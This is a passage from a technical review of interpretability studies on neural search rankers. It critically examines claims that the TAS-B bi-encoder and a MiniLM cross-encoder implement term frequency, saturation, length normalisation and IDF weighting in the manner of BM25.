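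| Edit to the document | Chen and colleagues | van Marken and Petcu | Savolainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query term at the end, top documents | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 raise the score | 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 raise it | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 raise it |
| Query term at the start, top documents | No result given | 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 lower it | All near zero; three of the four heads are the lowest |
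| Query term removed | No important heads | Left out as unreliable | No result given |
| Query term at the end, Spanish and Chinese | No result given | No result given | No important heads |

The difference over head 3.8 probably comes from a mistake in the data. According to the 2024 paper, the baseline document has the filler "a" where the perturbed document has the added query term, but Van Marken and Petcu found that the code put the filler somewhere else. Suppose the perturbed document reads "heavy snow in NYC snowfall" and the baseline reads "a heavy snow in NYC". Both have five words, but the four shared words are each one place further right in the baseline. A patch at the third position then replaces "snow" with "in", and patching a whole head causes similar mismatches throughout the text. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of the extra "snowfall" with that of the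 misaligned words.

When the filler was in the right place, most of the effect shifted from the earlier occurrences to the inserted word, though the earlier ones kept some influence, and head 3.8 was no longer among the important heads. This weakens the original suggestion that TAS-B stores term frequency mainly at a word's first occurrence.

Savolainen and colleagues recovered all four heads, but they used the finished dataset they had received instead of rebuilding it. If that dataset contained the misplaced filler, as the code did, their replication would have reproduced head 3.8 along with the error. Their result confirms that the original analysis runs as described, but it is not independent support for the fourth head.

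#### The removal test

Chen and colleagues found no important heads when they removed query terms, and took this as a further sign that the heads only amplify relevance. Van Marken and Petcu counted 1,837 replacements in 1,029 documents, about 10% of the total. The other 90% did not contain the chosen term, so their "original" and "altered" versions were identical. That left no difference to trace, and the patching measure divides by that difference. The failure to find important heads is therefore almost no evidence about TAS-B.

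If the chosen query term was also missing from 90% of the documents in the insertion test, most insertions raised its count from zero to one. The test would then mainly measure whether TAS-B responds to the presence of a word rather than its frequency. Chen and colleagues chose the 100 queries separately for the two tests, so the 90% figure may not apply to the insertion test. But they chose queries with large effects, and a first occurrence usually adds more than a second or third, so their selection would tend to favour words that most of the documents lacked.

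#### Where the word stands

Heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 do not add a plain count of query terms to the residual stream for later layers to turn into relevance. Such a count should raise the score wherever the term appears, just as BM25 gives "snowfall" the same credit anywhere in a document. In the replications, however, when the extra term came first, copying these heads' outputs from the higher-scoring document lowered the score in one study and had almost no effect in the other.

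The score itself also depends on position. Chen and colleagues moved the inserted term step by step through the documents for five queries. In the example they plot, the average score fell as the term moved towards the end. They suspected that this effect comes from the training data, where titles precede the text and the first words are therefore often the most informative.

A later experiment on other models makes this type of explanation more plausible. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight language models as bi-encoders on sets of about 41,000 examples. The answers in each set were in the first, middle or last third of the documents, or spread evenly across all three. Models trained on answers from one third became best at finding answers there. Yu and colleagues measured sensitivity to position as one minus the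 ratio of a model's worst NDCG@10 to its best across positions. For BERT-base, it was 0.28 after training on early answers, 0.53 after late ones and 0.14 after the even mixture.

Yu and colleagues also note that relevant information in MS MARCO is heavily concentrated near the start of documents. Their models did not include TAS-B, but it probably learned its preference for early terms from this data. Patching experiments that use the start of a document therefore test something different from those that use the end. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark built to separate length from position, reports that position bias in embedding models grows with document length.

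#### Spanish and Chinese

Savolainen and colleagues repeated the insertion test on mMARCO, a multilingual version of MS MARCO. In both Spanish and Chinese, the effect of the extra term again started at the inserted word and reached CLS in the late layers. They concluded that the location of term-frequency information generalises across languages.

Some of this similarity would appear in any language, because the edit begins at one word and the score comes from CLS, so the agreement on late layers is only modest evidence. The absence of important heads seems more informative. TAS-B learned mainly from English, and in the other two languages an extra query term raised the score without any one head contributing much. The effect of a query term can evidently reach CLS without the four heads. This is consistent with what Parry and colleagues found when they tested English texts not selected for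 large effects, where no single head of a bi-encoder stood out either.

### Repetition

Under TFC2, the axiom behind BM25's saturation, each further occurrence of a term should add less to a document's score than the one before. Van Marken and Petcu tested this by appending copies of a query term to documents. For each value of *K* from 1 to 10, the baseline document ended in *K* copies of the term and one "a", and the perturbed document ended in *K* + 1 copies. With *K* = 3, for instance, the baseline ended in three copies of "snowfall" and an "a", and the perturbed document ended in four copies of "snowfall".

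The extra copy often lowered the score, in about 8% of pairs at *K* = 1 and 39% at *K* = 10, after which the share levelled off. Under BM25, another copy always raises the score, if only slightly, as long as the word's IDF is positive and the length stays the same. TAS-B therefore violates TFC1 in these pairs, and TFC2 presupposes TFC1. The exact percentages should not be given too much weight, because a passage that ends in eleven copies of "snowfall" is unlike anything in the training data, and a lower score may even be appropriate for it.

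Van Marken and Petcu then dropped the pairs in which the score fell and patched the heads on the rest. Four heads stood out: patching 1.0 and 1.9 strongly lowered the score, and patching 0.9 and 1.6 mostly raised it. To show that these heads follow TFC2, they fitted the curve *a* log(*K*) + *b* to the absolute value of each head's average effect on the top documents. They used values of *K* only up to 5 because the effects fluctuated beyond that.

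| Heads | *a* | *b* | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.9 | 6.47 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 and 1.6 | 2.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

*R*² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for. Both values are high, but they don't establish that TAS-B implements saturation.

Because of the excluded pairs, the fits describe the heads only in cases where another copy still raised the score, so they can't support the claim that TAS-B obeys TFC2 in general. For example, if at *K* = 10 an extra copy adds 0.05 to the score in 61 pairs and subtracts 0.05 in 39, the average gain is 0.011. Excluding the 39 pairs raises the average to 0.05 and makes every repetition seem to help. The excluded share also grows with *K*, so each point on the curve comes from a differently selected set of documents.

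The fitted effects are also a problem because they grow with *K*, whereas under TFC2 the gain from each extra copy should shrink. The patching measure divides a patch's effect by the gain from the extra copy, so it can grow in size even when the patch's effect stays the same. Suppose patching a head always lowers the score by 0.10, while the extra copy adds 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.05. The measure gives −0.5, −1 and −2. If the logarithm is natural, the fitted curve for 1.0 and 1.9 rises from 0.67 at *K* = 1 to about 11 at *K* = 5. At 11, the patch moved the score eleven times as far as the extra word did, which looks more like the result of a very small denominator than evidence of a mechanism for saturation.

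Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff use a measure that avoids this. In place of the score difference Δ between the two documents, they divide by

$$\sqrt{1+\Delta^2}$$

In the example, the three values would all be about −0.10. (The price is that full recovery no longer always gives 1. With Δ = 2 it gives 0.89.)

Finally, five points are very few for distinguishing a logarithm from a straight line. Even if the effects followed a logarithm perfectly from *K* = 1 to 5, a straight line would still reach an *R*² of 0.95. The *R*² of 0.92 for heads 0.9 and 1.6 is therefore no evidence against a straight line. Van Marken and Petcu also prove that *a* log(*K*) + *b* grows more slowly than any straight line. This is true of the function, but it can't establish that the heads follow it.

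The experiment does show that repeated copies soon stop helping much. In preliminary runs up to *K* = 50, the gains beyond ten copies were below 0.5%. This resembles saturation, though attention can produce it without a dedicated mechanism. TAS-B's curve sometimes turns downwards, unlike BM25's.

### Length

Savolainen and colleagues also looked for a length signal, guided by the axiom LNC1, under which adding a non-query word to a document should not raise its score. They first added a single word, either a filler word or "guantanamo", which occurs in none of their queries or documents. Neither lowered the score consistently. This is not evidence against a BM25-style length discount, because one extra word in a 50-word document of average length reduces BM25's credit for a single match by only 0.8%.

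They therefore made a much larger edit, doubling each document's length with copies of "guantanamo", and compared the result with the same document followed by padding, the blank tokens used to bring texts to equal length. The added copies reliably lowered the score. Patching then showed an effect only at CLS in the later layers. When the added words came last, almost every head had a mildly positive effect. When they came first, two heads had distinctly positive effects and two had distinctly negative ones, all far weaker than those of the heads from the term-frequency experiment. Savolainen and colleagues concluded that TAS-B stores document length at CLS.

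However, the edit changes the passage's subject as well as its length. "Guantanamo" is a rare word with a very specific meaning, and it makes up half the edited text. A passage about snowfall becomes one about snowfall and Guantanamo, so its vector should move towards the new subject even if TAS-B doesn't represent length. Savolainen and colleagues also tried copies of "a", but settled on "guantanamo" against padding because that lowered the score most consistently. The choice of word would have made little difference if only the number of words mattered.

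The patching results can't settle the question, because CLS collects everything that affects the score, including a change of subject. The lack of any effect at the added words may be an artefact, because BERT-type models normally block attention to padding. If TAS-B did so here, no other position could attend to the positions where the researchers patched in "guantanamo", so no patch there could have changed the score.

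A cleaner test of length would add text without adding a subject. The axiom LNC2 provides one because it concerns documents that repeat their own text. In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2024) found that BM25 satisfied LNC2 in over 99% of cases on a collection of arguments, and that TAS-B violated it more than any other model they tested. (Savolainen and colleagues cite this as a result about LNC1.) Like the DistilBERT ranker that Câmara and Hauff tested, TAS-B seems to give lower scores to doubled documents. These violations are therefore better evidence than the "guantanamo" test that length itself, or something closely tied to it, lowers the score. However, they are evidence about behaviour and don't locate a mechanism.

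Experiments with natural sentences on other bi-encoders gave similar results. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia passages and wrote 250 queries for each test, such as "What series is Lost Verizon part of?" In one test, the first document contained only the sentence with the answer, that "Lost Verizon" is an episode of The Simpsons. The second also included the rest of the passage, which didn't name the episode again. The retrievers scored the shorter document higher, even though the added text was on the same subject. In another test, both documents contained the answer and two more sentences. Scores were higher when those sentences named the subject of the query again.

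In these retrievers, as in BM25, scores rise with repeated mentions and fall with length. Fayyaz and colleagues think the length effect is dilution, because a fixed-size vector has to represent the whole text and added material leaves less of it for the sentence that matters. This would not require any component to measure length. The resulting penalty can be much harsher than BM25's, which is deliberately partial. Fayyaz and colleagues paired a short document that repeated the queried name but lacked the answer with a longer one that contained the answer surrounded by eight unrelated sentences. Dragon+, one of the two best retrievers in their comparison on ordinary questions, preferred the document with the answer in only 1.2% of cases.

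### Which claims survive

Both replications found that an extra query term usually raises TAS-B's score and that its effect reaches CLS in layers 4 and 5. This is the broadest claim about TAS-B and the best supported.

The claim about heads holds in a narrower form. Heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 matter when a query term comes at the end of an English document that already ranks high, for queries where inserting a term has a large effect. The evidence for head 3.8 disappears when the filler is corrected. The heads do not form a general term counter, because the result does not hold when the term is at the start of the document. No comparable evidence links particular heads to saturation or length.

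How the signal gets from the early heads to CLS is still unclear. The original study found no important heads in layers 4 and 5, where the transfer happens. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff later applied path patching to TAS-B and four other bi-encoders, using 118 queries and documents that differed only in gendered words. In TAS-B, they traced the score differences to heads 5.3 and 5.11, which receive part of their input from 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10. They argue that these late heads carry term matches as well as gender, partly because attention to query words was higher in relevant documents.

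Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff's other argument is less convincing. Ablating the late heads did not shrink the largest score gaps between gendered and neutral versions, which came from pairs where the neutral word also appeared in the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?" They take this as a sign that the heads carry the match, but removing heads that carry it should have reduced the gap. The result suggests that at least part of the matching signal reaches the final vector by another route. The reported paths also start no earlier than layer 4, so they don't connect with heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3.

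## How a cross-encoder matches terms and weighs their rarity

In a cross-encoder, attention heads can compare query words with document words directly. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, traced how the results of that comparison reach the score in ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The paper is the published version of *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*. Its running example is the query "Where is Wellesley" with the document "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts." In the order in which the network runs, the circuit has these parts:

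| Part | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | None | Supplies a measure of rarity, high for "Wellesley" and low for "is" |
| Matching heads | Layers 0 to 4: 0.8, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1, 4.9. Layers 5 and 6: 5.7, 5.9, 6.3, 6.5. Layers 7 and 8: 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.8 | Find "Wellesley", and to a lesser degree "college", in the document |
| Query contextualization heads | 8.10, 9.11 | Copy the match signal of "Wellesley" to "where" and "is" |
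| Relevance scoring heads | 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 10.10 | Bring the match signals to CLS, mostly with more weight on rarer words |

Lu and colleagues found these parts in the opposite order, by path patching backwards from the score on 2,000 random examples. The examples came from query-document pairs that Chen and colleagues had selected for large effects in TAS-B, so Lu and colleagues identified the circuit on a favourable sample of queries.

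### Matching heads

A matching head attends strongly from the query word "Wellesley" to the same word in the document, and more weakly to related words. It then adds the information it collects to the query word's residual stream, so evidence about the document starts to build up at the query's positions.

To check that these heads respond to meaning, Lu and colleagues correlated the attention from each query word to each document word with the similarity of the two words' embeddings. The average correlation was 0.50 for the 13 matching heads and 0.13 for the others.

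The correlation between attention and word similarity separates the matching heads from the rest, but it doesn't show that they match similar words and not just identical ones. For example, a ten-word document might contain one word identical to the query word, with a similarity of 1, and nine others with similarities between 0.1 and 0.4. A head that gave half its attention to the identical word and split the rest evenly among the other nine would ignore the differences in similarity among them, yet its correlation would be above 0.8.

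The patching experiments are better evidence for soft-TF, the count that gives partial credit to similar words. Lu and colleagues appended a query word to one set of documents and a related word to the other. To choose the related word, they had GPT-4o propose 20 candidates and picked the one with the embedding most similar to the query word's. They measured every head's direct effect on the score in both sets. The effects correlated at 0.99, so the same heads carry both kinds of match to the score. The correlation was 0.83 when they went one step further back and traced the signals into the scoring heads.

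These correlations show which heads respond to a match, but not how much the match changes the score. The scoring heads changed the score more for exact matches than for similar words. Lu and colleagues measured similarity with the cross-encoder's own embeddings, according to the first version of their paper. The test therefore shows that the ranker raises a passage's score for words it represents as close, though those words may not make the passage more relevant. In one of their examples, the similar word for "Quebec" is "Toronto", and a passage about Toronto rarely answers a question about Quebec.

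#### Removing the matching heads

Lu and colleagues also replaced the outputs of all 13 heads with average values. The mean score fell from 5.146 to −4.394 for documents with an added query word, and from −1.998 to −4.611 for documents with an added similar word. If we convert these means to probabilities of relevance with a sigmoid, they fall from 99.4% to 1.2% and from 11.9% to 1.0%, respectively.

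Removing these 13 heads lowered one group's score much more than the other's, which shrank the gap between them from 7.1 points to 0.2. Both groups come from the same base documents, so without these heads the model seems to lose most of its ability to tell an exact match from a similar word. However, the paper doesn't compare this result with removing 13 other heads, or report NDCG for the model after the removal. Disabling about a tenth of the model's 144 heads might do considerable harm whichever heads they are.

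### Why a head prefers similar words

The patching results don't explain how a head recognises a match. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, looked for the answer in the weights of MonoBERT, another BERT-based cross-encoder. A head's match score between two positions depends on their vectors and on a fixed matrix *A*, which comes from the head's weights. They split the vector of a query token into a part *c*<sub>q</sub> that all query tokens share and a part *x* for the token's own meaning. For a document token, the corresponding parts are *c*<sub>d</sub> and *y*. If the remaining terms are negligible, the match score is

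$$s \approx c_q^{\top}A\,c_d + x^{\top}A\,y$$

The first term doesn't depend on the words. If it is larger than the corresponding term for two document tokens, the head favours attention between query and document over attention within the document. The second term determines which words match. To find out whether it favours similar words, Vast and colleagues decomposed *A* into pairs of directions *u*<sub>k</sub> and *v*<sub>k</sub> with strengths σ<sub>k</sub>, and computed

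$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot v_k)$$

This sum equals the trace of *A*, the total of its diagonal entries. It is also the average match score of a random vector with itself, if its entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In a head with a large positive trace, a word therefore tends to match itself and words with nearly the same vector. The heads that Vast and colleagues identified as matching heads tended to have both properties.

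This would explain why exact and similar matches take the same path in MiniLM, since a head of this kind can hardly detect one without the other. Soft-TF may not have needed separate training. However, the MonoBERT analysis is a correlation across heads and assumes that the leftover terms are close to zero.

#### Matching words in context

Vast and colleagues compared attention in relevant passages with attention in randomly chosen ones. They concluded that heads in the early and middle layers match the words themselves, while later heads match tokens whose vectors already reflect the surrounding text. In these later heads, "bank" in a query about rivers could match "bank" in a passage about flooding better than "bank" in a passage about loans. Vast and colleagues found the same two stages in a larger study of MiniLM and two sizes of MonoBERT.

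Lu and colleagues' results suggest a simpler mechanism, in which even the late matching heads compare mostly context-free words. When they patched into these heads, the strongest direct influence came from the embeddings, and very little came from earlier attention heads or MLP layers. But the researchers edited the text by adding a single word after its end, as in "Quebec is a small city in Canada. Toronto." Such a word has almost no context to draw on, so this experiment was unlikely to reveal matching that depends on context.

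### Repeated words and longer documents

Lu and colleagues sum a query word's attention over all document words and use this matching score as an approximation of soft-TF. The word's attention weights always sum to one, but the score can vary because a head can put some of that weight outside the document. Vast and colleagues found that MonoBERT's matching heads attend mainly to the separators and to CLS when there is nothing to match. The share of attention that goes to the document therefore indicates roughly how much the head matched there.

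To test for saturation, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o write five sentences about a query term, each beginning with a pronoun, such as "It is in Canada." They then replaced the pronouns with the term one at a time, which kept the length almost constant. In most matching heads, attention to the term rose sharply with its first occurrence and only slightly with later ones. Attention to unrelated words hardly changed.

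The pattern agrees with BM25, but any head whose weights sum to one will show something like it. The continued rise in attention after the first occurrence is more interesting. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads signal more than the presence of a word. They mention a patching experiment in support, but the figure they cite for it plots attention weights, not how much the later occurrences changed the score.

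#### A contradiction about length

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of document length by appending up to five irrelevant sentences to a document. They predicted that attention to the query's matches would fall. The published paper's main text reports that attention decreased, but its appendix and the caption of the plotted data report an increase, which the appendix says occurred for matching and non-matching words alike. The paper's first version reports only an increase, so they probably measured an increase and the published main text is probably wrong.

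A length discount does not easily explain an increase in attention. If the match scores between words stay the same, extra words can only reduce attention to the existing ones. Attention to a matched word could rise only if the extra text changed the match scores or if the researchers' normalisation made the results depend on length. They don't say how they normalised.

The ranker's scores did fall as the irrelevant text grew. Lu and colleagues suggest that the matching heads mix several signals, which the model later separates, but they identify no component that does this. If attention rises with length, the matching heads would tend to raise a longer document's score, and any discount would have to come from elsewhere. The irrelevant sentences also change what the document is about, as the copies of "guantanamo" did in the TAS-B test, so the fall in score may not be a response to length.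 A length discount in this model's matching heads therefore remains unproven.

### Sharing a match across the query

By layer 8, each query word's position holds a signal of how well the document matches that word. Heads 8.10 and 9.11 then move these signals between query positions. In both heads, all the query words attend mainly to the one or two rarest, and attention correlates with IDF at 0.78 for head 8.10 and 0.83 for head 9.11. In the example, the positions of "where" and "is" receive part of the match signal for "Wellesley".

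BM25 has no such step, since it scores each query term separately. A little algebra shows how much of a departure this is. Let *m*<sub>u</sub> be the match signal of query word *u*, and *a*<sub>tu</sub> the share of it that the heads add at the position of word *t*. If the model later gives position *t* the weight *w*<sub>t</sub>, the total is

$$\sum_t w_t\Big(m_t+\sum_u a_{tu}\,m_u\Big)=\sum_u m_u\Big(w_u+\sum_t w_t\,a_{tu}\Big)$$

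The right-hand side is still a weighted sum of matches, as in BM25, but each word's weight now depends on the rest of the query, whereas BM25 gives a word the same IDF in every query. Lu and colleagues use rarity weights of 0.06 for "where", 0.02 for "is" and 0.69 for "Wellesley" in their illustration. If the heads added half of the signal for "Wellesley" at all three positions, its effective weight would rise from 0.69 to about 1.08, and the other two weights would stay the same.

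This holds only if the shares depend on the query alone. In a cross-encoder they can also depend on the document, and then no fixed set of weights would reproduce the score. Lu and colleagues left this question to future work. They also didn't separately test what these two heads contribute to ranking quality, so their evidence for the heads' role comes from path patching and the attention patterns.

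### How the signals reach CLS

Four heads in layer 10 have the largest direct effects on the score. In all four, CLS attends to the query words and not to the document, which it can afford to do because the query positions already contain the evidence. Lu and colleagues' first version gives figures for each head:

| Head | Correlation of attention with IDF | Average IDF of the words it attends to |
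|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.878 | 2.704 |
| 10.4 | 0.780 | 2.171 |
| 10.7 | 0.798 | 1.983 |
| 10.10 | 0.206 | 1.457 |

The averages weight each query word by the attention it receives. Lu and colleagues conclude that the heads attend to different parts of the query, with 10.1 attending to the rarest words, 10.4 and 10.7 to words of middle to high rarity, and 10.10 to the most common. The figures support the claim about 10.1 better than the claim about 10.10. A head that attends more to common words should have a negative correlation with IDF, but 10.10's is slightly positive. A more cautious reading is that 10.1, 10.4 and 10.7 favour rare words to different degrees, while 10.10 has little preference.

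#### How attention can multiply

BM25 multiplies each term's frequency by its rarity, and attention offers a natural way to do the same. The output of a scoring head at CLS is

$$\sum_{t\in q}\alpha_t\,v_t$$

where α<sub>t</sub> is the attention to query word *t* and *v*<sub>t</sub> is the information at its position. If rarity determines α<sub>t</sub> and the strength of the match determines *v*<sub>t</sub>, each term of the sum is a product of the two, as in BM25. The attention weights sum to one, so they can only express how rare a word is compared with the rest of the query. That needn't matter for ranking. Dividing every IDF by the total IDF of the query divides all its scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

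In the illustration, three matching heads give "Wellesley" scores of 1.3, 1.002 and 1.52, which average 1.27. The averages for "where" and "is" are 0.49 and 1.00. Multiplying each average by the term's rarity weight from before gives 0.03 for "where", 0.02 for "is" and 0.88 for "Wellesley", which add up to 0.93. The exact match on "is" contributes about 2% of the total, and "Wellesley" about 95%.

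This account requires the match and rarity signals to be separate. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between the matching scores and the rarity measure in the embedding matrix. They also patched the paths from the matching heads to the scoring heads' query vectors, which help determine what the CLS token attends to (these are attention queries, not search queries). This hardly changed the score, so they concluded that the matching heads don't control which words the scoring heads prioritise.

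That test leaves out the more likely way for a match to affect attention. A head's attention also depends on the key vector at each position it can attend to, and information about a single query word would enter there. If a strong match for "Wellesley" changed that word's key vector, CLS might attend to the word more, and α<sub>t</sub> would then depend on the match as well as on rarity. The paper reports no patching of the key vectors.

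#### Other routes to the score

Vast and colleagues examined the same cross-encoder with two different methods. One uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to separating a relevant passage from a non-relevant one. The other learns to block as much attention as possible while preserving the model's predictions. On the 2019 TREC test, blocking attention lowered MiniLM's NDCG@10 from 0.74 to 0.71, a difference that was not statistically significant.

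In MiniLM, both methods largely agreed with path patching. The query and document exchange information through the early and middle layers, the important transfers go to the query in layers 8 and 9, and information then moves from the query to CLS within one to three layers. The agreement is good evidence for this overall route because the methods are so different and the tests included topics outside the training data. In the two MonoBERT models, CLS collects information from both the query and the document, over more layers than in MiniLM.

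MonoBERT also ranks almost as well without attention from the query to the document. When Vast and colleagues blocked it, NDCG@10 fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. Blocking attention from the document to the query gave 0.79, and neither drop was significant. Blocking attention among the document's own words lowered the score much more, to 0.67. A random order scored 0.48 on this test. Either direction of attention between query and document seems able to largely make up for the loss of the other.

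Schlatt, Fröbe and Hagen (2023), in *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders*, similarly found that cross-encoders rerank effectively when query tokens can't attend to the passage. MiniLM's matching heads use that attention to build up evidence at the query's positions, so other cross-encoders can match terms without the same circuit.

### Rarity in BERT's word vectors

The scoring heads need some measure of rarity, but a cross-encoder can't compute one from its input, because IDF describes a whole collection and the model receives only one query and one document at a time. It must have learned during training which words are rare.

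Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, trained linear probes to predict the IDF of each token in MS MARCO queries, then correlated the predictions with the true values. The correlation was 0.04 for random word vectors, and 0.78 and 0.95 for Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single vector. It was 0.97 for BERT's input embeddings, even before BERT had any training in ranking. One likely reason is that BERT was trained to guess hidden words, and information about which words are common helps with that task.

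The correlation of 0.97 is a little less impressive than it looks because it was computed within each query. Suppose the six words of a query have IDF values of 2, 1, 0.5, 5, 0.5 and 9. A probe that could only distinguish the two content words from the four function words would already reach 0.91. Still, GloVe's 0.95 and BERT's 0.97 leave little doubt that both encode information about IDF.

The signal weakens across the layers of the original BERT, where the correlation fell from 0.96 in the first layer to 0.80 in the last. It fell only to 0.82 after fine-tuning for ranking, and to 0.90 after prefix-tuning, another training method. In the last layer of the original BERT, no head's attention from CLS to the query correlated with IDF above 0.08, but after training for ranking two heads reached between 0.44 and 0.53. These two heads resemble MiniLM's scoring heads, although the models that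 Choi and colleagues trained were bi-encoders. Most of the other heads favoured common words, often more strongly than before.

Choi and colleagues point out that none of this shows that a ranker uses IDF. They also tried to improve ranking by encouraging the upper layers to retain IDF during fine-tuning, but ranking did not improve, perhaps because BERT already encoded enough information about term rarity.

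#### Rare words in ColBERT

The trained models in that study were versions of ColBERT, a bi-encoder that keeps one vector for every token. For each query token, ColBERT finds the document token with the most similar vector, and it adds up these similarities to get the score. This makes each query word's contribution easy to isolate. *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2020) removed one word's contribution at a time and measured how similar the new ranking was to the original. The similarity correlated with IDF at −0.4, so removing a rarer word tended to change the ranking more.

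This is partly because ColBERT splits many rare words into several pieces, and each piece adds its own similarity to the score. The relation also weakened for the rarest words. Formal and colleagues suggest this is partly because BM25 had selected the candidates. If almost every candidate contains the rare word, matching it does little to separate them.

They also measured how much more similarity a query word gets when its best match is the same word rather than a different one. This advantage rose with IDF (correlation 0.67). In the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", it was 0.11 for "of" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy".

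ColBERT can favour rare words without a separate rarity weight, apparently because their vectors change less with context. A rare query word therefore reliably matches the same word in a document. For each word piece, Formal and colleagues measured how closely its vectors in different documents point in the same direction, and this correlated with IDF at 0.77. A common word takes on the meaning of its surroundings. In the query "when did family feud come out?", for example, the best match for "come" was a word outside the query, such as "released" or "july", in 97% of the documents. Fine-tuning for ranking strengthened both effects.

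### Rarity in MiniLM's embedding matrix

In MiniLM, Lu and colleagues looked for a more specific location. They applied singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple layers. For the embedding matrix *W*, with one row for each of 30,522 tokens,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

Each *v*<sub>i</sub> is a direction in the space of word vectors, and *u*<sub>i</sub> holds one number per token, measuring how far that token's vector extends in that direction. The strength σ<sub>i</sub> is largest for the first layer, so that layer accounts for more of the matrix than any other. Its list of numbers, *U*<sub>0</sub>, works like a dictionary that maps each token to its number.

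The values in *U*<sub>0</sub> correlated with IDF in MS MARCO at −0.71, so rarer tokens tend to have lower values. That is a close relation for a single direction chosen without reference to IDF, but it accounts for only about half of the variance in IDF (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The much higher correlations from probing aren't directly comparable, because they come from another model and from words within single queries, but they suggest that other directions may also contain information about rarity.

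#### The editing test

To test whether the ranker uses these numbers, Lu and colleagues wrote two artificial documents for the query "computer science department number": "computer computer computer" and "science science science". They then edited the entry for "computer" in *U*<sub>0</sub> and rebuilt the embedding matrix. If the entry acts as an IDF, a lower value should make "computer" count for more and raise the first document's score.

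Averaged over all the queries, raising the rarity of the first query word in the embeddings increased the first document's score more than the second's, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Attention from CLS to the edited word in head 10.1 changed in the same way. This is the best evidence that rarity in the embeddings affects the score through the scoring heads.

Lu and colleagues call the effect monotonic, meaning that a larger edit always has a larger effect, but the curves reverse slightly in places. They interpret these reversals as a sign that edits work best within a certain range. The reversals may occur because the edits are so large. *U*<sub>0</sub> has length 1 and 30,522 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.006. The edits multiplied entries by up to 40, which must take most words far outside the range of real ones. BERT-type models also rescale each embedding to a standard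 size before the first layer, so a very large component in one direction shrinks everything else that identifies the word.

The main result has a second possible explanation. The edit changes every occurrence of "computer" in the query and the document. Moving both copies a long way in the same direction could make them match more strongly, which would raise soft-TF instead of the rarity weight. The change in head 10.1 suggests that this is not the whole effect, but it doesn't measure how much of the higher score comes from each source. Editing the word only in the query would be a better test, since the scoring heads read it there. An equally large edit in a direction unrelated to IDF would also be a useful control, but the paper reports neither.

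#### Down-weighting offensive words

Lu and colleagues also tried the edit as a safety measure. They inserted words from a public list of obscene and offensive terms into ordinary documents and kept the 17,537 cases in which the insertion clearly raised the score. After they lowered the words' rarity in the embedding matrix, the document with the offensive word ranked below the clean one in 80.4% of these cases.

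They report that NDCG remained at 0.9861 after an edit with a factor of −1200, "only a 1.39% drop", so the unedited model must have scored 1.0. No ranker scores that high against human judgments on MS MARCO, so they probably compared the edited model's rankings with the unedited model's. If so, the edit hardly changed the order of documents, as one would expect when few queries or documents contain the edited words.

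The trial also provides little evidence about IDF. In BM25, a word that isn't in the query, however rare, affects the score only through length. The offensive words raised scores, so this ranker was responding to them in some other way, perhaps through soft matches with query words. The factor of −1200 was also 30 times the largest in the editing test, and may have made the words unrecognisable.

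#### Fitting rarity to a new subject

A word's rarity depends on the collection. "Cholesterol" is rare on the web but common in articles about nutrition. Lu and colleagues therefore adjusted the entries in *U*<sub>0</sub> to the IDF values of NFCorpus, a nutrition collection, before fine-tuning the cross-encoder on that collection. Fine-tuning the whole model after this adjustment gave the best results at the top rank. The adjustment also helped when they fine-tuned only the embedding matrix.

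They found no significant difference between fine-tuning the whole model and fine-tuning only the embeddings, and suggest that adapting to a new subject mainly means adapting the embeddings. The experiment used only three random seeds and one dataset, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It is also unclear how much of any benefit comes from rarity, because fine-tuning the embedding matrix can change everything else about a word's vector, including which other words it matches.

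## Whether the parts add up to BM25

From these parts, Lu and colleagues conclude that the cross-encoder computes a semantic variant of BM25. Their argument has four premises:

1. The network contains every ingredient of BM25: term frequency (in its soft form), rarity, saturation and a length discount.
2. Each ingredient affects the score.
3. The scoring heads combine the ingredients as BM25 does, by multiplying each query word's match by its rarity and adding up the products.
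4. This computation accounts for most of the model's ranking.

There is fairly good evidence that soft-TF and rarity are present in the model and affect its output. The evidence for saturation and a length discount is much weaker. Almost any head would show the attention pattern cited for saturation, and the paper's statements about length contradict each other. Without saturation and a length discount, BM25 reduces to TF-IDF, an older formula that multiplies each term's count by its rarity. The experiments on single components therefore support a semantic TF-IDF at least as well as a semantic BM25.

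### The linear model

To find out how the parts combine, Lu and colleagues built a simple imitation of the cross-encoder and checked how well it predicts the real scores. They took two numbers from the network for each query token *i*. *R*<sub>i</sub> is the token's entry in *U*<sub>0</sub> with the sign reversed, so rarer words tend to have higher values. *M*<sub>i</sub> is the token's total attention to the document in the 13 matching heads, with a learned weight for each head. A linear regression then predicts the score of a query with *n* tokens as

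$$\hat{s}(q,d)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i R_i+b_i M_i+g_i R_i M_i\right)$$

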